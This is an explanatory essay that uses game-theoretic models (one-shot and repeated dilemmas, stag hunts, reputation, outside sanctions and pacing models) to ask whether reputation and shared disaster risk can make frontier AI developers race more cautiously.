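# Reputation and repeated play among AI developers: can sanctions and stigma shift the race toward caution?

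## What are AI developers racing for, and what could reputation change?

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their time. In December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google (Gemini). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, usually counts as a fourth. The rocket company SpaceX now owns it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek come next.

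The leading developers are close together. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its capability index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57, Google's best entry at 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that in the first week of November another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led with 60 points to Opus 5.5's 59. Google had gone from eight points behind to one ahead in under two weeks.

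Being first brings money. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's prospectus (the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a hostile account of the company's politics, points out that Anthropic also boasts of a $30 trillion market still to win. Investors care about speed too. AI stocks fell in September when the heads of the rival companies called for a slowdown. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that this kind of market reaction puts strong pressure on a company not to slow down, even if it sincerely wants to.

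Despite the money at stake, it is unclear how much a company gains by going first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the usual advantages. A pioneer can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. But a latecomer can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that latecomers do better overall. The race could also go on indefinitely, with each company trying to stay ahead.

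Since 2019, AI has begun to help build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that this process, recursive self-improvement, has begun across the industry. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. If a lead in AI speeds up the leader's next round of research, the latecomer's advantages shrink.

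Careful work takes time and money that could have gone into speed. A developer has to curate data, test the system and study its likely effects, and sometimes it must do new research to find out how to make the system reliable. It may also have to hold back a finished product or drop a lucrative one. Anthropic delayed the main training run of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That is a long delay when rankings can change in two weeks. Amodei wants the industry to go further and practise what he calls pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities more slowly than it could so that safety work keeps up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

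### A game with one round

The difficulty arises even with two developers, A and B, making a single decision. Each chooses either safe play (slower development with precautions) or unsafe play (faster development without them). In the table, which uses made-up numbers, the first figure in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
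| A plays unsafe | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to play safe, A can get 4 by playing safe or 6 by playing unsafe, so it plays unsafe. If A expects B to play unsafe, it can get 0 by playing safe or 2 by playing unsafe, so it still plays unsafe. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, though each would have got 4 if both had played safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by making one choice whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither made it.

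Trusting B gives A no reason to play safe here. If A thinks B will play safe with probability *p*, safe play is worth 4*p* to A and unsafe play is worth 4*p* + 2, so unsafe play is better by 2 however much A trusts B.

With more companies, the same logic produces a race to the bottom. When one company cuts its safety work and moves up the expected ranking, the others cut theirs to catch up, and they all end up roughly where they started but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, who also profit from getting to market early, don't do this because regulators, courts and customers in older industries already make safety failures expensive for the firm that causes them. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI.

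### When carelessness can ruin everyone

The table leaves out the possibility that unsafe play destroys everyone, including the developer who gains by it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, adds that possibility and arrives at a different game.

In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds alone, there is a chance *q* that it loses control of the result and both sides lose *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W* and leaves the other side worse off. The expected payoff from building alone is therefore (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Below that threshold, the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, neither wants to break a mutual pause, though each would still build if it expected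 the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together, but will each hunt rabbits alone if they doubt the other will turn up.

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side considering whether to break a mutual pause has an opponent that isn't racing and so can't win.

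The first table changes in the same way if any unsafe play, by one developer or both, carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −20 to each.

| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 4, 4 | −2, 3.4 |
| A plays unsafe | 3.4, −2 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Each developer now does best by playing safe if the other does, though unsafe play is still the best reply to unsafe play. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B, and it does better by playing safe if it is more than 75% sure that B will. If two careless developers make the disaster twice as likely as one does, mutual unsafe play is worth −2.4 to each, and A should play safe even against a careless rival.

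How far this applies to the actual race depends on what the developers believe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both given odds of 10% or more for an AI catastrophe. Amodei's range is 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. At 25%, doom need only be three times as bad as winning is good for the argument to apply. But one reader of the Prisoner's Dilemma essay commented that an executive who expects superintelligence to save them personally from ageing and death may put an enormous value on getting it soon, and doom would then have to be much worse to outweigh winning. A single developer that thinks the danger is negligible is also enough to prevent mutual caution, because it plays by the first table whatever anyone else thinks, and a worried rival that knows this does best to play unsafe too.

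The size of the decision also matters. The essay is about whether to build superintelligence, but developers more often make decisions such as whether to spend another month on testing, and each of these carries much less risk. With a 1% chance of the same disaster, unsafe play against a careful rival is worth 5.74, well above 4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The same two companies could be in a stag hunt over the whole race and a prisoner's dilemma over most of the decisions within it.

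The companies' own statements sound more like the stag hunt. Martin thinks they see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each would keep racing even with that assurance. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in Anthropic's prospectus. Apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company will slow down only if the industry does. However, a company risks little by saying it would slow down if everyone else did.

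### What makes careful conduct easier

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable standard of care while still competing on everything else. Each factor corresponds to something in the first table. Most of the examples come from a plain-language summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

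| Factor | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The chance a developer gives to its rival playing safe | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | Raises the 4 for mutual safe play | Firms pool methods for managing the same risks |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 for a lone safe player | The EU bars products with lead solder, so a firm that keeps using it takes no sales there from firms that comply |
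| Low advantage | Lowers the 6 for a lone unsafe player | A non-standard USB plug fits nobody's device |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 2 for mutual unsafe play | The Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole US nuclear industry, which then set up its own inspectorate |

They don't all work equally well alone. If the last one lowers the 2 to −1, as if disaster struck only when both developers were careless, each wants to play safe if it expects the other to be careless, but to be careless if it trusts the other to play safe. Lowering the 6 is more dependable because once it falls below 4, nobody gains by cheating on a careful rival. Unfortunately, close competition raises the 6, since a small shortcut is worth more when it can change who leads, and the leading developers are very close.

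### Reputation, sanctions and stigma

Outsiders can lower the 6 too. A developer's reputation is what others expect of it because of its record. A reputational sanction is the loss it suffers when people trust it less and deal with it on worse terms or not at all. For example, a customer buys elsewhere, an engineer turns down a job, or a lender charges more interest. A legal penalty is a fine or an order that an authority can enforce even if nobody thinks worse of the firm. Stigma is disapproval of an activity or group as such, and it falls on anyone who takes part, however carefully.

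In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused on principle to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation is a legal measure that courts can uphold or strike down. But Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because customers may delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Reputational sanctions push a company towards whatever the people imposing them want, which isn't always caution.

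They can also encourage caution. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to choose it, and that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take an interest in that practice. He gives no figures and is not a neutral source. The mechanism is still plausible, but it depends on recruits distinguishing between developers. Stigma that leads graduates to refuse work at any AI company may make the whole industry harder to staff, but it gives no developer a reason to be more careful than its competitors.

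In the first table, outsiders would have to reduce an unsafe developer's payoff by more than 2 to make it switch to safe play. Safe play is then the better reply to either kind of rival. But the penalty applies only if outsiders discover the unsafe play, so a loss of 5 with a 30% chance of discovery averages 1.5, which is too little. Askell and colleagues expect discovery to be hard because customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and they add that many of the people an AI system harms may never have been its customers. Outsiders also need a safer developer to switch to. If both developers are unsafe, customers may stay where they are, which removes the penalty and makes unsafe play the best reply to unsafe play again.

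A developer might therefore hold back for any of three reasons. It may fear a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else. This fear can work even when no one is watching, but only if the developer believes in the danger, and formal models differ on how much caution this fear produces. The developer may also fear how a rival will respond. That requires a next round, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game with only one. Or it may fear losing the trust of customers, staff, investors and governments, who would have to learn what it did and be willing to act on it.

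## When does repeated play keep rivals careful?

Developers release new models every few months, and each can respond to what the others did last time. A developer that skips a month of testing may win this round, but its rival may respond by skipping its own tests from then on. Decades before anyone applied the idea to AI, economists worked out when the prospect of such a response restrains people, often while trying to explain how companies keep prices high without a contract.

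### How much the future has to count

Suppose A and B play the game in the first payoff table repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each gets 4 if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that each plays safe until the other plays unsafe, then plays unsafe for ever.

If B breaks this truce, it gets 6 instead of 4 in that round, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 2 instead of 4, a loss of 2. Whether the losses outweigh the gain depends on B's discount factor, *d*, which is the present value, between 0 and 1, of one unit of payoff in the next round. The later losses are worth 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + …, or 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which at least equals the gain of 2 when *d* is at least 0.5. The same threshold can be calculated from the table as (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), the gain from cheating divided by the drop from cheating to punishment.

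An ordinary company easily meets this threshold. If a round lasts a month and B discounts the future at 10% a year, *d* is about 0.99.

But A can respond only once it discovers the breach. If the breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, including the one in which it happens, B earns 6 in each of those rounds and 2 in each round after that. Cheating is then worth an average of 6(1 − *d*ᵏ) + 2*d*ᵏ per round over the whole game, compared with 4 for the truce. The truce holds if *d*ᵏ is at least 0.5.

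| Rounds before A responds | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The race may also end, leaving no later round in which to punish a breach. If each round has a chance *h* of being the last, the next round is worth only *d*(1 − *h*) as much as this one, and this lower number has to pass the test. If the companies discount the future at 10% a year and there is no risk of the race ending, B would have to hide a breach for more than seven years to profit from it. With a 5% chance of the race ending each month, B would have to hide it for only about a year, and with a 10% chance, about six months. Slow detection and the fear that the race is nearly over matter much more than the companies' ordinary impatience.

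An outside sanction lowers the *d* needed to keep the truce. If customers take 1 from B in the round when it breaks the truce, B gains only 1 by cheating, and *d* need only be a third. If they take 2, B gains nothing. If they keep taking 1 for as long as B plays unsafe, *d* need only be a quarter, though customers have little reason to continue once both developers are racing. Delay weakens the sanction's effect too. If a breach stays hidden for four rounds and customers start taking 1 a round only after that, the required *d* falls only from 0.84 to 0.80.

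### If one winner ends the race

Rivals can't sustain a truce if they both know which round is the last. In that round nobody can retaliate later, so both play unsafe. Both know this in the round before, so playing safe then can't secure safe play in the last round, and they play unsafe then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, including the first. It also undermines threats. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces one new competitor after another. The store would like to scare off the later ones by fighting the first, but everyone knows that it won't fight the last, so the threat fails from the start.

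Nobody knows when, or whether, the AI race will end, and this uncertainty helps sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from shared certainty about the number of rounds can make cooperation possible again. But an uncertain ending can still cause the same unravelling if both sides expect it to become likely enough. Suppose A and B know that from round 50 on, every round has at least a 60% chance of being the last. The effective discount factor from then on is at most 0.4, so both will race from round 50 whatever has happened before. Racing in round 49 therefore can't make later rounds any worse for them, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to round 48 and every earlier round, so they never cooperate at all.

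A prize for winning makes caution harder to sustain because it raises the gain from cheating, while the chance that the race ends reduces the expected punishment. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of ending the race, and the winner then takes a prize *W*. If both developers behave alike, each is equally likely to win, but a lone unsafe developer wins 70% of the time. One round of cheating now gains B the usual 2 plus 0.1 × 0.2 × *W*. B then loses 2 in each later round, but on average only nine take place, so even a perfectly patient B loses only 18. B gains from cheating overall if the prize is worth more than 800, the equivalent of 200 rounds of mutual safe play.

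These numbers are invented, but prizes of that relative size are not absurd in AI. The $30 trillion market that Karpf says Anthropic boasts of is nearly 1,800 times the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue isn't profit and no company will win the whole market, so the ratio only hints at what executives may have in mind. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own research until nobody can catch it may see an even larger prize. If A thinks B holds this belief, that is enough to break the truce, even if the belief is false.

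Repeated play is more likely to keep rivals careful if the race has no endpoint. Askell and colleagues considered the case for a definite endpoint speculative, but they cite work showing that perpetual races tend to become monopolies, with one firm so far ahead that the others stop trying. They note that a firm with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. It also has less reason to fear retaliation.

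*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states racing towards an AI breakthrough. The leader can offer to share some discoveries if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. When the rewards for being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If it is too large, the leader doesn't fear the laggard enough to make a deal. Paying the laggard in cash doesn't work either, because the laggard knows from the start that the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to be caught. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again. On this argument, it is useful that today's leading developers are close together, since each can still hurt the others by speeding up. However, being close also makes small shortcuts more tempting.

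### Racing is an equilibrium too

Even when players value the future enough to sustain a truce, other outcomes are possible. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this by showing that two patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the other could force on it. This result is known as the folk theorem.

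In the first table, A and B can each secure 2 by playing unsafe, so any feasible pair of averages above 2 is possible in equilibrium. Examples include permanent mutual caution, worth 4 each, and an arrangement in which both cut corners in three rounds out of four, which averages 2.5 each. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because neither can gain by being careful alone. Two developers could therefore satisfy every condition above and still race because each expects the other to.

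The theory therefore can't predict that repeated play will make developers careful, but it can rule caution out. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, the threshold is also one half. Below it, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium. At one half, many other equilibria become possible, including full cooperation. Which one the players reach has to depend on something else, such as a public promise, an industry standard or a history of good conduct.

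After a breach, both sides can punish for a set number of rounds and then return to the truce. With the payoffs here, one round of mutual racing is never enough, because B gains 2 now and loses 2 later, when payoffs count for less. Two rounds are enough if *d* is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Shorter punishments deter only more patient rivals, but they do less damage when someone triggers them by mistake.

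### What breaks a truce

Mistakes are likely when rivals can't directly see what the others have done. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members can't observe one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces or when demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms compete hard for a fixed period and then go back to colluding.

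In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but cooperation still breaks down occasionally. When weak demand lowers the price, every firm can work out the cause, yet they all fight a price war because cheating would become profitable if they didn't.

Suppose a breach by A or B sets off an alarm half the time, a careful round sets one off a tenth of the time, and any alarm leads to permanent racing. The discount factor then has to be at least 0.77 instead of 0.5, and the truce lasts ten rounds on average even if both developers keep to it. If a careful round is at least half as likely as a breach to set off an alarm, no amount of patience is enough.

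AI developers get plenty of ambiguous signals. When Google went from eight points behind to one point ahead in under two weeks, the score alone couldn't show whether it had found a better method or cut its testing. Green and Porter also assume an industry that stays stable over time, so that firms can learn what a normal price looks like, and the AI industry has not had such a stable period.

A sudden rise in the stakes can break a truce even when everyone knows who did what. In Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), all the firms can see how strong demand is before they set their prices. In a boom, a firm that undercuts the others wins an unusually large market today, but the punishment falls in later rounds, when demand will on average be back to normal. The cartel therefore lowers its prices in the boom to reduce the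 temptation to undercut. Rotemberg and Saloner report that evidence from the railroads of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and the price of cement fits the model.

With *d* at 0.8, the truce between A and B can survive a round with stakes up to four times the usual size. Above that, one of them will cheat unless they agree in advance to a looser standard for that round. In AI, a round with unusually high stakes may also be the one in which carelessness is most dangerous.

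Steady growth, by contrast, makes a truce slightly easier to sustain. If every payoff grows by 5% a round, later punishments grow too, and the required discount factor falls to 0.48. A truce is at risk when today's prize is large compared with everything that will follow. A single breakthrough that settles who dominates the AI market could therefore break a truce, while growth alone need not.

More players usually make a truce harder to keep. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model of price competition, a firm that undercuts the others can take the whole market for a round. If demand is constant and the cartel then collapses for good, *N* equal firms need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*N* to keep the cartel together, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. These figures are probably too strict for AI, because a developer that skips its tests won't capture every customer.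 But a developer can't direct its retaliation at one offender. If A answers B's shortcut by racing, it puts pressure on every other company, including those that kept the truce. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's result needs an extra condition, that the players' payoffs can vary separately, so that the group can later reward those who carry out a punishment.

Finally, both sides may prefer to call off the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that after B cheats, A can either race forever and get 2 a round, or forgive B and get 4. If the two can talk, they'll probably agree to drop the punishment. B can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter it. A has even more reason to forgive if unsafe play risks a disaster, because punishing B would then endanger A and everybody else.

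Their remedy for the prisoner's dilemma is to punish only the offender. If B breaks the truce, B plays safe and A plays unsafe in the next round, and then both return to the truce. A gets 6 in the punishment round, so it has no reason to skip it. B gains 2 by cheating but gives up 4 a round later, so it gains nothing overall if *d* is at least 0.5. Under the same condition, B has no reason to resist the punishment, because resisting gains 2 now but postpones the punishment by a round.

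For AI developers, this would mean that a company caught cutting corners stops advancing while its rival catches up. A company seems unlikely to agree to that if it thinks the next round could decide the race.

### A reputation for caution

Backward induction predicts immediate defection in a repeated prisoners' dilemma with a known end. But people in experiments often cooperate for a good while, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues noted in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). They showed that a small doubt about the other player's motives or behavior can explain this cooperation.

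Suppose B thinks there is a slight chance that A isn't calculating and simply plays tit for tat, starting out safe and then copying B's last move. If A is calculating, it has a reason to imitate this behaviour, because once it plays unsafe against a careful B, B knows what A is and both race until the end. As long as many rounds remain, A does better to keep B in doubt, and B does better to play safe because A may well copy what it does. Both therefore cooperate until near the end. In this model, A's reputation is the probability B assigns to A being the tit-for-tat type.

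Their proof implies that, with the payoffs used here and a 10% doubt, a calculating A answers safe play with safe play whenever more than 82 rounds remain. With a 1% doubt, the threshold is 802 rounds. Both figures are upper limits, and the researchers say the true ones are lower. The number of rounds in which anyone plays unsafe also has a ceiling that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game, so in a long game nearly every round is safe. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appears to predict well.

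Kreps and colleagues also have a version closer to the AI race, in which each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating, as a developer that fears disaster would in a stag hunt. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but it isn't guaranteed, and it requires both players to have this suspicion. If everyone knows that A would cheat a careful rival for gain, A's suspicion that B has better motives doesn't help.

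A developer could be careful for years only because it wants others to think it is cautious. That caution is useful while it lasts, but the developer has the least reason to continue it when few rounds remain. Its good record is therefore weakest as evidence about the final rounds, which may matter most. For example, a company that accepts a costly delay to a training run today might still rush when it thinks it is about to win.

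The theory doesn't imply caution in particular, either. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that almost any of the folk theorem's outcomes can arise in a long finite game, depending on what kind of odd behaviour the players suspect. The outcome would be different if everyone took a developer for a compulsive racer than if they thought it might play tit for tat.

### Leaving the punishment to others

So far, A has had to punish B itself, by racing, but others can do it instead. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) considers medieval merchants who might never meet the same partner twice. If a merchant cheats and his later partners all know about it, each can cheat him in return, and anyone who fails to punish him can be punished too. With the payoffs from the first table, this deters cheating when *d* is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for two permanent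 rivals.

If traders know only their own past dealings and never meet again, everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues therefore add a judge who keeps records but cannot seize goods or jail anyone. Before a deal, a trader can pay a fee to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. A trader who is cheated can pay to complain, and the judge may award damages. If the cheat doesn't pay them, the judge records the debt, and nobody will trade honestly with him again. Only traders who paid to check the record before the deal may complain, which gives each trader a private reason to keep informed.

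Such a system can work even when costs are high. In one of their examples, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest deal. Checking the record takes a third of the profit from an honest deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages is lost before it reaches the cheated trader. Traders still behave honestly if the discount factor is 0.9.

Their account of medieval trade is less well supported than their mathematics. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens calls the idea of a special merchants' law a myth and argues that merchants had little need for one. The model shows that records can support honesty under certain conditions, but it isn't good evidence that they did so in medieval trade.

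The record can also be very simple. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved a folk theorem for communities in which people change partners and each person carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that others update by fixed rules. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, add that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately. The frontier developers are a small group, but they cannot see much of what their rivals do to make a model safe.

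For AI, a major advantage of outside punishment is that no developer has to race to carry it out. The careless developer loses business or staff, and the careful ones can stay careful.

But the merchants in the model know when they have been cheated and can complain to the judge, which an AI developer's customers often can't do. The judge must also be honest. Milgrom and colleagues show that a judge who earns enough from a reputation for honesty can resist some kinds of corruption, though they don't claim to cover them all. An evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income would be less able to resist.

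Sanctions by outsiders also work only if the developer will want something from those outsiders later. In the model, a cheat pays damages only if future trade is worth more to him than the damages. A company that expects its next system to make it unbeatable may not think it will need anyone's business after that.

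## Does a shared risk of disaster make rivals slow down without punishment?

The truces described so far depend on somebody punishing the careless developer. In a stag hunt, fear of a shared disaster can restrain developers without punishment. But developers choose their speed repeatedly as the danger changes. Two economic models from late 2026 are about how much the fear slows them in that situation.

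### An early model with one choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The more enmity a team feels, the less it values a rival's success, from 1 with no enmity (it doesn't care who wins) to 0 with the most the model allows (losing is as bad as a disaster).

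Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and skill ranges from 0 to 2. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own skill, the model gives a 33% chance of disaster. If each also knows the other's skill, the chance is 42%, because a leading team takes fewer precautions when it can see a rival close behind. With five teams, the chance is 60% when no team knows any skills, and 67% whether teams know only their own skill or everyone's. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance from 33% to 19% when each knows only its own skill, and from 42% to 23% when each knows both.

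Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find in their 2013 model that information makes a race more dangerous, and the result doesn't hold everywhere. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise risk if states learn that they are close, but lower it if they learn that they are far apart. The teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, so they never react to one another. When developers choose repeatedly, seeing a rival's progress lets them respond to it.

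### Two developers and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two developers that can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of AI safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do.

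Disaster cannot strike while the more capable developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time and permanently ends both developers' profits. The hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs, may grow as that developer moves further above the threshold. Until disaster strikes, each unit of a developer's capability raises its own profit by *α* and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, *β*.

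For example, let *α* be 20% and *β* 10%. A developer at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, while the threshold rises by half a unit a year. Both developers start exactly at the threshold and discount the future at 15% a year.

If both move at the threshold speed, their profits grow by 5% a year, and the future is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current annual profit, to each. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. Racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.02), or 14.3 times current annual profit, if the hazard is a constant 2% a year, but only 7.7 times if it is a constant 8%.

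| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10 | 14.3 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 8% a year | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

At 2%, a developer that always races is guaranteed at least 14.3, because its rival can't overtake it and would do it less harm by going slower. So neither developer will accept 10.

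At 8%, both developers would rather pace together, but each still races if it expects the other to. A developer that slows down alone from a level start loses ground without removing any danger, because its rival keeps pushing the frontier forward. This is again a stag hunt, while the 2% case is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

At 12%, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A developer slightly ahead gains by dropping to the threshold for a while, even if its rival keeps racing, because it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up.

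The two cut-offs come from comparing the hazard with the growth that a developer gives up. When both slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in annual profit growth, which is 5% here, so permanent pacing is impossible if the hazard is below 5%. When only the leader slows, it loses (1 − *g*)*α*, or 10%, because its rival's progress keeps hurting it. Racing at all times is therefore impossible if the hazard is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. If the hazard isn't constant, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

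In this model, pacing can last without punishment. In the pacing equilibrium, a developer bases its speed only on current capabilities and the threshold, not on who has broken a promise. A developer that is behind runs at full speed until it catches up, so a rival that pulls ahead can keep its lead only by racing forever. A leader near the threshold slows or pauses to let the other catch up, and then both move with the threshold.

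Faster safety research makes pacing easier because careful developers then give up less speed. If the threshold rose by 0.8 units a year instead of 0.5, the cut-offs would fall to 2% and 4%, and even the 2% hazard would be just enough to sustain pacing. Patience mattered a lot in the previous section, but here it makes no difference if the hazard is constant. It helps only if the hazard grows during the race, because patient developers care more about the later, more dangerous years.

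Pacing also requires the developers to start near the threshold. Existing systems above it remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting is also risky. With an 8% hazard, two evenly matched developers do better to race if safety research would need more than about 2.3 years to catch up. Pacing can therefore fail because it began too late, even if both developers would have kept to it had it started earlier.

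### What threats add

Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole history of play, including the threat from the previous section to race for ever after any breach. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each developer as mutual racing. With the profits assumed here, that condition gives the same lower cut-off as before, so the threat gives developers another way to sustain pacing but doesn't make permanent pacing possible at any lower hazard.

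If the hazard is below the lower cut-off and the developers discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium is a permanent race, whatever they threaten. This is a demanding condition, because with the *α* and *β* used here, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 50% a year. If the developers discount less heavily, other equilibria may exist. In some cases, threats of punishment can sustain one in which both developers earn more than by pacing, partly by taking turns at risky development. This is more dangerous for everyone else than pacing.

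Unlike real developers, the two in the model know the hazard and agree on it. The only cost of a disaster in the model is lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if developers also cared about the harm to society.

### Progress that rivals can't see

A developer may use its best model internally long before releasing it to the public. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a capability and releasing it. The capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the developer releases it.

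The lag lets a developer race in secret while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the first developer has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which it keeps for as long as both race. Between the cut-offs, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Pacing fails below the lower cut-off whatever the lag, but can survive any lag above the upper one because racing isn't worthwhile there even in secret.

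How short the lag must be depends on how much is at stake in the comparison. With the numbers above, formulas in the paper give these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.1% a year | About 10 weeks |
| 5.5% a year | About 1 year |
| 8% a year | About 8 years |

Secrecy is therefore most damaging when developers only slightly prefer pacing to racing. These limits would be a tenth as long if profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, which may be closer to conditions in AI. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator embedded in the company. They name the evaluation organisation METR as a possible model.

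*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers that can each stop only permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so it ends when both stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than a developer would if it believed its rival was about to stop advancing. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

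The same paper also considers the possibility that a rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster news about the rival can then make matters worse at first, because each side loses little by continuing until it is certain the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe only when news is faster still.

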